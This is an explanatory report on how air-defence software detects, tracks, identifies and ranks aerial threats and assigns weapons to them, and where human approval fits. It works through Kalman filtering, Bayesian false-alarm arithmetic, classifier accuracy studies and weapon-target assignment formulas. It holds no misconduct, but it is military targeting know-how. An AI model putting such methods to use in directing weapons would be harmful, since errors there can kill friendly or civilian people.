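# Human supervision of AI that identifies air threats and directs weapons to them

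## The steps from detecting an aircraft to firing at it

Air defence means finding hostile aircraft, missiles and drones and stopping them before they reach their targets. At a disused Dutch airbase in late September 2026, software from the Amsterdam company Intelic combined data from radars, sensors and cameras to pick out a mock enemy drone. A reconnaissance drone then checked the object with image recognition, and an interceptor drone flew out to meet it. A person made the final decision to launch, though Intelic's chief executive claimed that the process could be fully autonomous, according to Military Times' *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems ‘talk’ on Ukraine’s battlefield* (2026).

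That question combines three claims: that a person approved the shot, that the system could have fired without approval, and that approval improves the outcome. The Dutch test supports the first. The only evidence for the second is a statement by the man who sells the system. Testing the third would require comparing outcomes with and without approval, which one interception does not allow. The answer also depends on which decision is meant, because software makes or shapes most of the judgments between the first radar echo and the interception before anyone sees a request to fire.

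Military writers divide the process differently, but the differences are mostly in the labels. Mattes (2019), a US Air Force major, divides it into three stages in *Systems of Systems*: air surveillance (finding and following objects), battle management (judging the threat and committing a weapon) and weapons control (the chosen weapon finds, follows and strikes its target). The U.S. Army (2020) lists six steps in its field manual on air and missile defence: surveil; detect; track and identify; evaluate the threat and assign a weapon; engage; and assess.

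A *battle management system* is software that combines sensor data into one picture and helps direct weapons against what the picture shows. A current example is the US Army's Integrated Battle Command System, made by Northrop Grumman, which recommends which weapons to use, according to Shephard Media's *Battle management C2 systems are driving the next phase*. Such a recommendation is *decision support*, which is output that informs or proposes an action that a person then decides on. One system can offer decision support at one step and act by itself at the next.

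### Automation before AI, and after

Little of this automation began with machine learning. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, which the US Air Force opened in 1958 to defend against Soviet bombers, already covered most of the steps. Its computers turned raw radar data into tracks and calculated which defences had each target in range. An operator selected the target on a screen with a light gun, chose a defence and gave the order, which the machine forwarded by teleprinter. Later additions sent tracking data directly to Bomarc missiles and to the autopilots of some interceptor aircraft, which then held their course with no operator in between. In the 1980s, the US Navy's ship-borne Aegis system and the US Army's Patriot missile batteries linked radar, computer and missile so that they could fire automatically if the crew chose that setting. Learned classifiers, which recognise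 objects in images and signals, were added to these earlier forms of automation, as was newer planning software that proposes a *course of action*, a sequence of military steps such as which aircraft attacks which target and with what support.

The older systems run on rules and formulas that engineers wrote. A rule might mark a track as suspect if it is fast, descending, outside every agreed air corridor and silent when questioned by radio. An engineer can trace any output to the line of code behind it. In machine learning, developers instead give a program many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the right answers. Nobody writes the rule, and it is hard to predict what the program will do with an object unlike anything in the examples.

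Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace how military decision support has changed since the 1970s, when it relied on intricate decision trees. They complain that people now call almost any automation of a complex task "AI", and they want critics to name the particular system they mean, because an objection to one system often doesn't apply to another. In air defence, for example, how much a system does alone is separate from whether it uses machine learning. A gun that fires with no human involvement may contain no learned component, while a system with a learned image classifier may leave every decision to fire to a person.

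### From echo to track

*Detection* comes first. A radar sends out a pulse and measures how long the echo takes to return. The distance is the speed of light times the delay, divided by two, so an echo after one millisecond means the object is 150 kilometres away. The software registers a detection when the echo exceeds the background noise by a certain threshold. Lowering the threshold picks up more small drones but also more birds, rain and waves. Radars usually use conventional signal processing for this step, while learned software is more common with cameras. The crew can point sensors elsewhere or change what they search for, but they cannot recover an object that the processing has already discarded.

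One detection gives a position and little else. A *track* is the software's running estimate of one object's position, speed and direction, built from repeated detections. Suppose a radar sweeps past an aircraft every four seconds, and the track so far has it flying at 250 metres a second. The software predicts that it will be 1,000 metres further on at the next sweep. The radar then reports 1,060 metres. Both figures contain error, so the software settles between them:

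new estimate = prediction + *k* × (measurement − prediction)

Here *k* lies between 0 and 1. With *k* at 0.5, the new estimate is 1,030 metres, and the software also raises the estimated speed slightly. The Kalman filter, a standard method since the 1960s, recalculates *k* at each sweep from how uncertain the prediction and the radar measurement are. The filter applies statistics to motion and is not trained on examples.

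The harder part is deciding which detections belong together. Mattes gives the example of three tracks close together, which a sensor operator can treat as one aircraft or three. The choice changes how many weapons the defence commits. In newer systems, he adds, automation does much of this work and the operator supervises it. The operator can still merge, split or delete tracks, but must first notice that something is wrong. When two aircraft cross, software can also swap their tracks, so that any label attached to one track ends up on the wrong aircraft.

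### From track to target

*Identification* means judging whether a track is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The U.S. Army recognises two methods. Positive identification relies on what sensors observe about the object, including its reply to IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio question that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers. Procedural identification relies on agreed rules about who flies where, at what height, on what heading and when. Forces generally combine the two, and have long done so mostly by following written rules.

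The Army also distinguishes identification from classification, which establishes the type of object. This matters for learned software because an image classifier can recognise a model of drone from its shape, but both sides may fly that model, so the image alone may not justify the label "enemy drone". The commander with identification authority can overrule the software's label, and the Army normally keeps that authority at the highest level able to manage the engagement.

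*Threat evaluation* ranks the hostile tracks by how much harm they could do and how soon. For the Army it means working out the intended target, the predicted point of impact and the time of arrival. These are largely calculations from the track, which the software can do by formula. Human judgment comes in before the battle, when the joint force commander prioritizes the list of places to defend. A person can also reorder the threats during the battle, for example if an intelligence report contradicts the software's calculations.

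In *weapon assignment*, the software then proposes which weapon should engage which track. Range, position and remaining missiles limit the choice, and the software must keep two batteries from wasting missiles on one aircraft while another gets through. The usual methods are hand-written rules and mathematical optimisation. An operator who disagrees with the proposal can pick a different weapon or choose not to assign one.

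Layton's *AI-Enabled War-in-the-Air* proposes giving learning software a much larger share of these steps. Many cheap sensors would supply data to AI, which would build the air picture and predict the enemy's movements. A commander would then receive a ranked list of targets, with the best types of attack and their timing. Only after the commander approved the targets and types of attack would the software match particular weapons to particular targets and pass the weapons the data. The commander would not approve the individual pairings. Layton warns that such software is brittle and that an enemy can fool it.

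### From cue to result

The software can send the chosen weapon a *cue* within moments. A cue is target data that a weapon or sensor uses to point at the target and find it. It is not in itself an order to fire, so the crew can still hold fire once the launcher is pointing at the target.

The *decision to fire* belongs to what the U.S. Army calls an engagement authority, a commander with the power to permit the use of a weapon against a target. Depending on how the force has set up the system, a person approves each shot, has a chance to stop it, or has given permission in advance. In Mattes's scheme, this decision is the last step of battle management and confirms three earlier judgments: that the track is a threat, that the defence should engage it, and that this is the right weapon. Someone who approves the shot accepts all three, even if there was no time to examine each. At this step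 it is still possible to refuse, wait or ask for another sensor to check, but a few seconds later it mostly isn't.

*Guidance* takes the weapon to the target. A Patriot missile needs support from the ground radar during flight, so the crew may still be able to destroy it in the air. A Stinger, a small missile that a soldier can fire from the shoulder, homes in by itself and cannot be called back after launch. Classical control formulas steer most missiles, but learned software is now used in interceptor drones. In the Military Times account, Intelic's chief executive said that the AI in most such systems is in the drone itself, because a pilot steering by hand at those speeds would probably miss.

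*Assessment* is the step of determining whether the shot worked. If there is time, a crew can fire, check the result and fire again if the target is still flying, which the Army calls shoot-look-shoot. When time is short, the crew may fire a salvo of two missiles almost at once from different launchers, so a single human decision releases both. Software can report that a track has vanished or begun to fall, but a person may want better evidence before aiming the battery at another target.

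The time available for these steps depends on the threat. Four students at the US Naval Postgraduate School modelled the chain as 36 activities, 17 of them decisions that an AI aid could take over or speed up (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*). They simulated one incoming threat at a time. The slowest threat left the defence 58.65 minutes to respond, and people making every decision unaided always succeeded. The fastest left 1.51 minutes, or about five seconds per decision, and the defence succeeded only when automation cut the time taken by more than 97 per cent.

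If a 97 per cent time saving leaves a minute and a half, people were assumed to need roughly 50 minutes, or around three minutes for each decision. The students assigned times to the steps based on how long the threat left to respond, and they left timing real human decisions to future work. Their simulation makes a good case that people cannot make all 17 decisions against a fast missile, but it is much weaker evidence that a person cannot make one of them.

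### Weapons hold, tight and free

Armies deal with the shortage of time partly by settling some of the decision beforehand. Rules of engagement state the circumstances in which forces may fire, and within them a commander sets a weapons control status, a standing order that tells crews how much freedom they have. There are three:

- *Weapons hold*: crews may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.
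- *Weapons tight*: crews may fire only at targets positively identified as hostile.
- *Weapons free*: crews may fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

The status can differ from one area to another and change during the day. It matters most to the units with the least time to act. The U.S. Army accepts that crews of Avenger, a short-range missile vehicle, and of the guns that shoot down rockets and mortar rounds cannot wait for permission to pass down through several headquarters, so it delegates the decision to fire to the lowest level the rules allow. In an intense air battle, that can mean the leader of a single Avenger team.

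These orders also change the consequences of a software label. Suppose a friendly aircraft's IFF equipment has failed and the system marks its track as unknown. Under weapons tight, a crew that does not believe it is under attack may not shoot at the aircraft, and the danger is that a further error will change the label to "hostile". Under weapons free, the crew may shoot at it while it is still labelled "unknown".

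## How software decides that a track is a threat

A label such as "hostile" or "unknown" applies to a track, so a mistake in the track carries over to the label. One track may combine detections from several radars, cameras and radio receivers. The software has to work out which detections came from the same object before it can judge that object.

### Joining detections from several sensors

Combining data from several sensors, which engineers call *sensor fusion*, helps because different sensors have different weaknesses. A radar measures distance well and direction less well. At 10 kilometres, an error of half a degree puts the object 87 metres to one side. A single camera measures direction much more finely but gives little idea of distance. *Distinguishing a Drone from Birds Based on Trajectory Movement and Deep Learning* notes that radars and radio receivers have a longer range and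 work in any weather, but often have difficulty with very small objects among echoes from the ground. Microphones avoid that problem, according to a manufacturer interviewed for Fox News' *Pentagon exploring counter-drone systems to prevent incursions over national security facilities*.

The software first converts every detection to the same map and clock. It then predicts where each existing track would be at the time of the new detection and draws a region around that position, called a *gate*, where the track's next detection could plausibly fall.

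Suppose a track puts an aircraft 10,000 metres from a site, with a typical error of 50 metres (one standard deviation). A second radar at the site then measures 10,120 metres, with a typical error of 40. If both figures come from one aircraft, they should differ by about √(50² + 40²) = 64 metres. They differ by 120 metres, or 1.9 times as much. A common rule accepts anything up to three times, so the software joins the detection to the track and averages the two figures, with more weight on the more precise one:

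combined distance = (10,000/50² + 10,120/40²) ÷ (1/50² + 1/40²) ≈ 10,073 metres

The combined estimate has a typical error of 31 metres, smaller than that of either source alone. This holds only if both sources detected the same aircraft and their errors are independent.

When several objects fly close together, one detection can fall inside the gates of several tracks. Software then usually picks the set of pairings between detections and tracks with the smallest total mismatch. Some programs keep two or three sets until later detections rule out all but one.

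The software can merge two objects into one track. A radar beam one degree wide is about 870 metres across at a distance of 50 kilometres, so two aircraft in formation may return a single echo. Even separate echoes may fall in the same gate, the area around a track's predicted position where the software looks for the next echo. The software can also split one object into two tracks. If a radar points half a degree away from its assumed direction, it places an aircraft at 50 kilometres about 440 metres from where a neighbouring radar places it, and a second track may appear. The same can happen if the radars' clocks differ by two seconds, because an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second travels 500 metres in that time. Engineers can widen the gates to reduce splits, but this causes more merges.

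Both errors interfere with identification. If the software merges a hostile aircraft and a friendly one into a single track, the friendly aircraft's IFF reply makes both count as friendly. If it splits a friendly aircraft into two tracks, it attaches the reply to only one, and the other looks like a second aircraft flying alongside without replying. Under the rules, "unknown" is the correct label for that track, even though the second aircraft doesn't exist.

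### Type, ownership and intent

Calling a track a threat involves judging what type of object it is, whose it is, and what its pilot or operator intends. The U.S. Army calls the first judgment classification and the second identification.

A drone's model and location aren't enough to establish its operator's intent. US Northern Command, which defends American airspace, estimates that about 8,000 drones are in that airspace at any moment. One of its officials told Fox News that some of those in the wrong place belong to people who don't know they shouldn't be there. A hobbyist and a spy may also fly the same model. Knowing who owns an aircraft doesn't establish intent either, since an enemy state's airliner may threaten nobody.

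A camera image, like the one in the Dutch test, is evidence of an aircraft's type, but of its ownership only if the camera is close enough to show markings.

Radar can also give evidence of type, from the strength of the echo and from *micro-Doppler*, the small frequency shifts that moving parts such as wings and rotors add to it. In *Modular Performance Analysis of a Cascaded TDM-MIMO FMCW Radar*, a bird beats its wings about four times in half a second, while a drone's rotors complete at least 80 cycles. With a strong echo, the radar's classifier separated birds from drones about 99 per cent of the time. It told three types of drone apart only about 63 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 33, so a radar may establish that something is a drone without reliably identifying which type.

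Speed and height rule out some types of object, because no bird flies at 250 metres a second. They also hint at intent, but a fast descent towards a defended site could be either an attack or an airliner landing at a nearby airport. Flight plans and agreed corridors help to tell the two apart. An aircraft in the right corridor at the right time is probably the one in the plan, but a pilot who leaves the corridor may be avoiding a storm.

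A drone's radio control link can reveal its model and may also lead to its operator, which can help establish who owns the drone. The Bulgarian military police have a system that locates the operator by comparing data from several points, according to Fakti.bg's *A Bird Confused an Anti-Drone System During a Demonstration Near Slivnitsa*. This method fails when there is no radio link to detect. *Classification and detection of multiple UAVs using rational Gaussian wavelet neural networks* (2026) notes that drones that fly themselves or trail a fibre-optic cable have no such link.

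None of these sensors measures intent, so software has to infer it from the track's movement, or developers use the object's type instead. Chatterjee and Zaman (2026), in *Towards Airborne Object Detection*, trained one network to identify an object in a picture and rate its threat level. Their labelling criteria rated a fighter jet "high" and a civilian jet "low", regardless of who was flying it. In one of their two test sets, the threat ratings seem to just restate the object type, since the numbers of low, medium and high ratings (23, 27 and 794) exactly match the numbers of aeroplanes, of helicopters, and of drones and UAVs combined.

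### Combining evidence with Bayes' rule

Since no single piece of evidence settles the matter, software has to combine them. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to do it. It starts from the odds that a track is hostile before the new evidence arrives, and multiplies them by how much more often that evidence occurs with hostile tracks than with harmless ones:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if hostile) ÷ P(evidence if harmless)

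In an invented case, 5 of 100 tracks are hostile, and a classifier labels hostile and harmless tracks correctly 94 per cent of the time. On average it flags 0.94 × 5 = 4.7 hostile tracks and 0.06 × 95 = 5.7 harmless ones, so about 45 per cent of its 10.4 flags are correct. The formula gives the same answer, since multiplying odds of 5 to 95 by 0.94/0.06 (about 15.7) gives odds of 0.82 to 1.

A classifier that is "94 per cent accurate" correctly identified 94 per cent of hostile tracks and 94 per cent of harmless ones in tests where the testers already knew which were which. A crew needs to know how likely a flagged track is to be hostile, and that depends heavily on how many of the tracks are hostile. People tend to find this surprising because "94 per cent accurate" sounds like the share of flags that are right. That would be true if half of the tracks were hostile. But suppose that 8 of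 Northern Command's 8,000 drones are hostile. The same classifier would flag 7 or 8 of those and about 480 others, so less than 2 per cent of its flags would be right.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose that a different sensor, also right 94 per cent of the time, examines only the flagged tracks. It confirms 94 per cent of the 4.7 hostile ones, leaving 4.42, and wrongly confirms 6 per cent of the 5.7 harmless ones, leaving 0.34. A track that both checks flag is hostile about 93 per cent of the time. However, the second check also clears a few hostile tracks, so the average number missed rises from 0.30 to 0.58, an increase that a commander who expects nuclear-armed missiles may not want to accept.

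It is hard to make two checks independent, because two cameras may look through the same fog, and two classifiers may have been trained on the same photographs or take their data from the same wrongly merged track. A simple way to model this is to assume that the second check repeats the first one's answer in some share of cases and is independent in the rest. Each check on its own is still right 94 per cent of the time.

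| Share of cases in which the second check repeats the first | Hostile tracks with two flags | Harmless tracks with two flags | How often a double flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.42 | 0.34 | 93% |
| One in ten | 4.45 | 0.88 | 84% |
| One in five | 4.47 | 1.41 | 76% |
| Half | 4.56 | 3.02 | 60% |
| All | 4.70 | 5.70 | 45% |

If only one case in five has a shared cause, about four times as many harmless tracks get through as with independent checks. Software that multiplies the two ratios as if the checks were independent will still display 93 per cent. Testing each check separately won't reveal the problem, because each passes its own test. Engineers need to run both on the same tracks and count how often they are wrong together. The same arithmetic applies when the second check is a person. Someone who sees only the software's track and label falls in one of the lower rows of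 the table.

### What the accuracy studies measured

The figure of 94 per cent is close to one reported in *Review and Simulation-Based Analysis of Artificial Intelligence for Detection and Response* (Volkov, Brechka and colleagues, 2026), published in a Brazilian aerospace journal. The team, from Ukraine's air force university in Kharkiv, trained several kinds of classifier on synthetic data and two open image collections, one with more than 280,000 labelled objects in aerial photographs and the other with just over 1,000 images of aircraft and drones. They divided the data into five parts and tested on each part in turn. A network that worked on images reached 92.8 per cent accuracy. The best program at the final stage, which combined radar, infrared and satellite data, reached 93.8 per cent.

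Volkov and colleagues then simulated 18 attacks on sites such as power facilities and command posts, and the defence prevented 15 of them. The system took 2.1 seconds on average from detection to sending coordinates to the weapons. This doesn't include time for human checks on the system, which they leave to further research.

The design supports claims about speed in a simulation better than claims about accuracy in a war. Photographs taken from above are an odd choice of training data for a system whose cameras look up at the sky. The tests used held-back parts of the same collections, so they show little about how the system would perform with a different camera or in a different country. Simulated fog and rain alone cut the image network's accuracy from 94.3 to 86.7 per cent, though retraining brought the average back to 91.5 per cent.

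A missed missile and a flagged airliner also count equally in overall accuracy. With 1,000 objects, 93.8 per cent accuracy means 62 mistakes. If half of the objects are harmless, the software might have wrongly flagged anywhere from none to 62 of them, and only mistakes on harmless objects can lead to wrongful engagements. The study reports a false-alarm rate of 5.6 per cent without specifying whether this is the share of harmless objects that raise an alarm or the share of alarms that are false. In the example of 100 tracks, more than half of the flags are wrong under the first reading and about one in eighteen under the second. The simulations also did not model the misidentification of civilian aircraft, so their results cannot show how often it would happen.

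Chatterjee and Zaman report a more extreme case. Their results table gives 94 per cent accuracy for threat level on one set of images, though their text gives 80. The network reached the higher figure by rating practically every image "high", which was correct for 794 of the 844. It recognised none of the 50 with a lower rating. On their second set, it named the object correctly 96 per cent of the time, but the 1,961 bird pictures in the test all derived from 428 originals, which the researchers had rotated, flipped and rescaled to make more. Altered copies of the same photograph probably ended up in both the training and the test images, which would have made the test easier.

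Other researchers deliberately balance their test sets. *LAT-BirdDrone* reports a test on 350 bird and 315 drone trajectories. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025), about a camera system that protects birds of prey near wind turbines, used a test set of more than 100,000 images split equally among kites, other birds, aircraft and everything else. Balanced sets are sensible for comparing programs because a rare class counts as much as a common one. But few skies have as many drones as birds, and where birds greatly outnumber drones, a smaller share of drone alarms will be correct than in a balanced test.

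The share of alarms that are false is the more useful figure for air defence, and Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) measured it directly in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* At the German Aerospace Center, they trained seven versions of a widely used object detector on about 124,000 thermal camera images and tested them on 70,000 others. The version that missed the fewest drones still missed 42 per cent, and 37 per cent of its detections were false. The version with the lowest share of false detections, 3 per cent, missed 54 per cent of the drones. When they trained that version on other collections of thermal images and repeated the test, its share of false detections rose to as much as 76 per cent.

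The same cautious detector's miss rate also varied with the background, from 12 per cent of drones over water to 22 per cent against the sky and 68 per cent in urban scenes. It also repeatedly mistook aircraft for drones. These results are for single images, and a track combines many of them, so the software can miss a drone in one frame without losing track of it. But the misses aren't independent, because a drone that blends into an apartment block in one frame will probably do so in the next.

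*EGD-YOLO* (2025) reports its best results on a set of drone and bird pictures when the software used visible and infrared images together. About one detection in ten was still wrong.

The effect of bad weather on drone detection remains hard to assess because so few pictures show drones in it. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) found almost no real photographs with visible rain, snow or fog in public collections of drone images. Two collections described as including such conditions mostly show grey skies and snow on the ground. The researchers rendered 55,187 artificial images of bad weather, and training on them reduced both misses and false alarms on real pictures.

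Results from the field, where the sky contains a mix of objects, are scarcer still. Fakti.bg reported that the military police's system detected a bird instead of the drone intended as its target while Bulgaria's president and prime minister watched. The explanation on site was that the equipment was set to high sensitivity, which lets it find small objects but also makes it pick up birds. A single incident is not enough to calculate an error rate, but the same trade-off appears in controlled tests. *Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that examining each picture in pieces helped the software find small drones, but in one video it added false detections faster than true ones.

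### Unfamiliar objects and overconfident scores

All these tests assume that the object belongs to one of the classes that the software has learned. A standard classifier has no other answers to give. It calculates a raw score for each class and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100, usually with this formula:

share of class *i* = e^(score of *i*) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

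Suppose the classes are drone, bird and airliner, and the object is a weather balloon. The raw scores might be 6, 2 and 1, because the balloon looks slightly more like the drones in the training pictures than like anything else in them. The formula turns these scores into 98 per cent drone, 2 per cent bird and less than 1 per cent airliner. These percentages compare the three classes with one another and don't measure whether any of them fits. An operator who reads the 98 per cent as the probability that the object is a drone will be badly misled.

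*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) reports that radio-signal classifiers, too, often give confident wrong answers for types of drone that were not in their training data. It develops a remedy using *open-set recognition*, which lets the software label a signal "unknown" when it lies too far from every known class. The software then groups similar unknown signals into new classes and trains on them, along with old examples so that it can still recognize the earlier classes. "Unknown" is a better answer than a confident wrong one, but it describes the drone's type and doesn't establish whose drone it is, and under weapons free it doesn't prevent a crew from firing.

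Unfamiliar drones are common in war because forces can change a drone's parts or payload within weeks. Grimes, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Skies*, consider it impossible to keep a well-defined model of every variant. Manufacturers respond by retraining their classifiers faster. Lockheed Martin says in *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) that it uses mission data to update the learned parts of the Aegis system, so that its radar better separates true threats from other tracks. The company says that this now takes hours instead of weeks and that it has automated the testing, but it gives no error rates from before or after an update. A retrained classifier is in effect a new one, so error rates measured before retraining may no longer apply.

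The false alarm rate at a given threshold can also change with the background. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (2026) tested a drone detector that works by sound, set to give false alarms on 1 per cent of one set of background recordings. The rate stayed close to that on traffic noise but rose to between 1.9 and 2.5 per cent on a broader collection of sounds. In the version examined in detail, a few kinds of sound caused most of the false alarms. The rate is still low, but doubling it matters when most tracks are harmless. If the classifier in the example of 100 tracks wrongly flagged 12 per cent of harmless tracks instead of 6, a flag would be right 29 per cent of the time instead of 45.

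### Why a missing IFF reply does not prove hostility

IFF checks directly whether an aircraft is friendly, by sending a signal that calls for a coded reply. A correct reply is strong evidence of a friend, provided the software attaches it to the right track. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft's equipment may have failed or its crew may have loaded the wrong code. Its wing may also block the antenna during a turn, two aircraft may reply at once and garble each other's signals, or the equipment that sends the signal may be faulty. Civilian aircraft usually answer ordinary air traffic control signals but not the military code.

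Bayes' rule shows that failure to answer a military identification signal can be weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Suppose that 100 tracks consist of 5 hostile aircraft, 60 friendly military aircraft, and 35 civilian aircraft and drones that cannot answer the military code. If none of the hostile aircraft and 95 per cent of the friendly aircraft reply, the silent tracks are 5 hostile, 3 friendly and 35 civilian, so about 12 per cent are hostile. If flight plans and civilian signals identify all 35 civilian tracks, 63 per cent of the remaining silent tracks are hostile. A crew that fired at all of these would still shoot at three friendly aircraft along with the five hostile ones. The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg made that sort of mistake in December 2024, when they shot down a US Navy fighter.

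Interrogating an aircraft again helps if its first reply was lost during a turn, but not if its transponder has no power, because ten missing replies with the same cause provide no more evidence than one.

Small drones often carry no IFF equipment. *μDopplerTag* (Yerushalimov, Vovchuk and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting stickers on drones' rotor blades to change their radar echo in a way that a neural network can recognise. Crews could use them to identify their own drones. A drone without a sticker might be hostile, but it might also belong to a hobbyist or be a friendly drone whose sticker has come off.

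## How software ranks threats and proposes a weapon

When several tracks are labelled "hostile", the crew still has to decide which to deal with first and what to fire at it. Software splits this into two calculations. Threat evaluation ranks the tracks, and weapon assignment matches weapons to them. The ranking depends on the enemy and on the places at risk. The assignment also depends on what the defence has left to fire, so the most dangerous aircraft may get the second-best weapon, or none if it is out of range.

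Neither calculation checks an aircraft's identity. Roux and van Vuuren (2007), in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, count as threats all aircraft that a separate system has classified as hostile, near hostile or unknown. A friendly aircraft with a dead transponder can therefore be listed as a threat alongside enemy bombers.

### How movement becomes a score

Manufacturers usually keep the workings of these systems secret. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) describes a design that runs three kinds of model in parallel.

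The simplest software only flags an aircraft, for example when the aircraft enters a prohibited zone, starts jamming or suddenly flies much faster than its average speed. A flag draws the operator's attention but doesn't rank one aircraft above another.

Another method gives each aircraft a threat score between 0 and 1 for each defended place. One score uses the time the aircraft would take to arrive. The software can assume that the aircraft will hold its speed and course, or it can assume the worst case, in which the pilot turns as sharply as possible and flies straight at the place. Another uses the closest approach, which is how near the aircraft will pass to the place if it holds its present course.

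The urgency of a threat depends on the type of aircraft and its weapons. A bomber 30 kilometres from its target and approaching at 250 metres a second will reach it in two minutes. If the bomber carries a missile with a range of 20 kilometres, it can fire after 40 seconds. The design therefore allows a score based on the time until the pilot could release a weapon.

The software then combines the scores. Suppose the time score falls steadily from 1 for an immediate arrival to 0 at ten minutes, and the closest-approach score falls steadily from 1 for a direct overflight to 0 at 10 kilometres. Aircraft X will be nearest to an airbase in two minutes but will pass 6 kilometres to one side. Aircraft Y is five minutes away and heading straight for the base.

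| | Time score | Closest-approach score | Total with equal weights | Total if time counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft X | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Aircraft Y | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

With the same radar data, Y ranks first under equal weights and X ranks first under the other weights. If time counts exactly twice as much, they tie, and a slight turn by either pilot will then decide which ranks first.

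Someone has to choose those weights. *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026) applies the analytic hierarchy process, a general method dating from 1980, to air defence. Experts compare the factors two at a time, saying for instance that time matters three times as much as closest approach, and a calculation turns their answers into weights. The weights still depend on the experts' judgment, but the method makes that judgment explicit and exposes contradictions between their answers.

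The value of what the aircraft threatens comes in next. In Roux and van Vuuren's design, each place has a priority, and the priorities add up to 1:

threat score of an aircraft = sum over all places of (priority of the place × the aircraft's score against it)

Planners set each place's priority before deployment, based on how much the mission needs it, how hard it would be to repair and how vulnerable it is. Engineers presumably choose the scales, such as the ten minutes in the example. The operator can choose which models to switch on.

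Adding scores across places can hide an attack on a low-priority place. An aircraft that scores 1 against a bridge with a priority of 0.2, and 0 against everything else, has a total of 0.2. An aircraft that scores 0.5 against every place has a total of 0.5, even if it is only circling in the middle. An operator who sees only the totals might leave the bridge until last, whereas the separate scores for each place would show the attack on it.

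The third kind of model estimates the probability that an aircraft will destroy a particular place. Roughly, it multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that the attack hits and the probability that a hit destroys the place. This avoids adding quantities in different units, such as seconds and kilometres, which Roux and van Vuuren consider a common mistake in military models. Engineers can also test the estimated probabilities against events. But the calculation needs detailed knowledge of the enemy's weapons and habits, which is hard to get. The design lets an operator switch the model off when the data are poor.

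### The assignment formula

Weapon assignment has had a standard formula for decades. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, state it as choosing the numbers *x* that make this sum as small as possible:

expected loss = Σ*ⱼ* *Vⱼ* × Π*ᵢ* (1 − *pᵢⱼ*)^*xᵢⱼ*

*Vⱼ* is the value of threat *j*, which may come from its threat score. *pᵢⱼ* is the probability that one weapon of type *i* destroys that threat, and *xᵢⱼ* is how many weapons of that type the plan assigns to it. Σ means "add up over all threats" and Π means "multiply over all weapon types". The formula multiplies each threat's value by the probability that the threat survives everything fired at it, then adds the results. The plan cannot use more weapons of any type than the defence has.

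Suppose a bomber worth 10 and a drone worth 6 are approaching, and the defence has one weapon A and one weapon B. Weapon A would destroy the bomber with probability 0.9 and the drone with probability 0.8. For weapon B, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2.

The obvious method of choosing the best single pairing first can leave a higher expected loss than another assignment. Weapon A against the bomber removes 9 points of expected loss, more than any other pairing, but leaves B for the drone. The remaining expected loss is 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 from the bomber and 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 from the drone, a total of 5.8. Swapping the weapons lowers the total to 4.2, with 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 from the bomber and 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 from the drone.

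The swap is better because only weapon A is effective against the drone. Giving the bomber the weaker weapon loses 2.0, but giving the drone the stronger one gains 3.6. In their 2007 review, Roux and van Vuuren call the two approaches threat-by-threat and multi-threat assignment. The first works down the ranking and gives each threat the best weapon still available, while the second considers all the threats together.

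The formula assigns values to the threats rather than to the places they are heading for, so it can score two plans equally even when one protects those places better. Suppose that two missiles are flying at each of two power stations, any missile that gets through destroys its station, and the defence has two interceptors that each succeed 80 per cent of the time. If each missile has a value of 5, firing at any two of the four leaves an expected loss of 12. But engaging one missile per station saves neither station, because the other missile still gets through, while engaging both missiles aimed at one station gives that station a 64 per cent chance of surviving.

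Hosein and Athans (1990), in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*, study a version that assigns value to the power stations rather than to the threats. It deliberately leaves some stations undefended to protect others properly. It needs to know where each missile is heading, and without that information the defence has to value the threats instead. A person approving such a plan would want to know which power stations it leaves undefended.

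### Why large problems are hard, and how software gets round it

With two weapons and two threats, there are four ways to fire both weapons. With 20 different weapons and 20 threats, there are 20²⁰ ways to fire all the weapons, or about 10²⁶. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need more than 3 billion years to check them all.

There are better methods than checking every plan, but none is known to be fast in every case. Ahuja and colleagues credit Lloyd and Witsenhausen with proving in 1986 that the problem is *NP-complete*. It therefore belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody has found a method whose running time is sure to grow only moderately as the problem gets larger. A fast method for any one of them would give fast methods for all. Hosein and Athans take the result to mean that the running time of any exact method grows exponentially. Most computer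 scientists expect this, but nobody has proved it.

The result applies to the worst cases, and software often does much better. One technique, *branch and bound*, discards whole groups of plans at once. In the example, once the software has found the plan with a loss of 4.2, it can reject every plan that sends weapon A to the bomber, because the drone alone would then add at least 4.8 to the loss, wherever weapon B is sent.

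Before Ahuja and colleagues' work, no exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their exact method solved problems with up to 80 of each, and their approximate method came very close to the best plan for up to 200 of each within a few seconds. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) reports a method that can handle 10,000 weapons and targets on a laptop, and that solves exactly, in seconds, problems that used to take hours. This is conventional optimisation and needs no trained model. A single battery with a dozen launchers poses a far smaller problem, and Northrop Grumman reports that its software produces plans in a quarter of a second. Finding the plan with the lowest expected loss is therefore unlikely to be the main difficulty, at least when the list of threats stays fixed.

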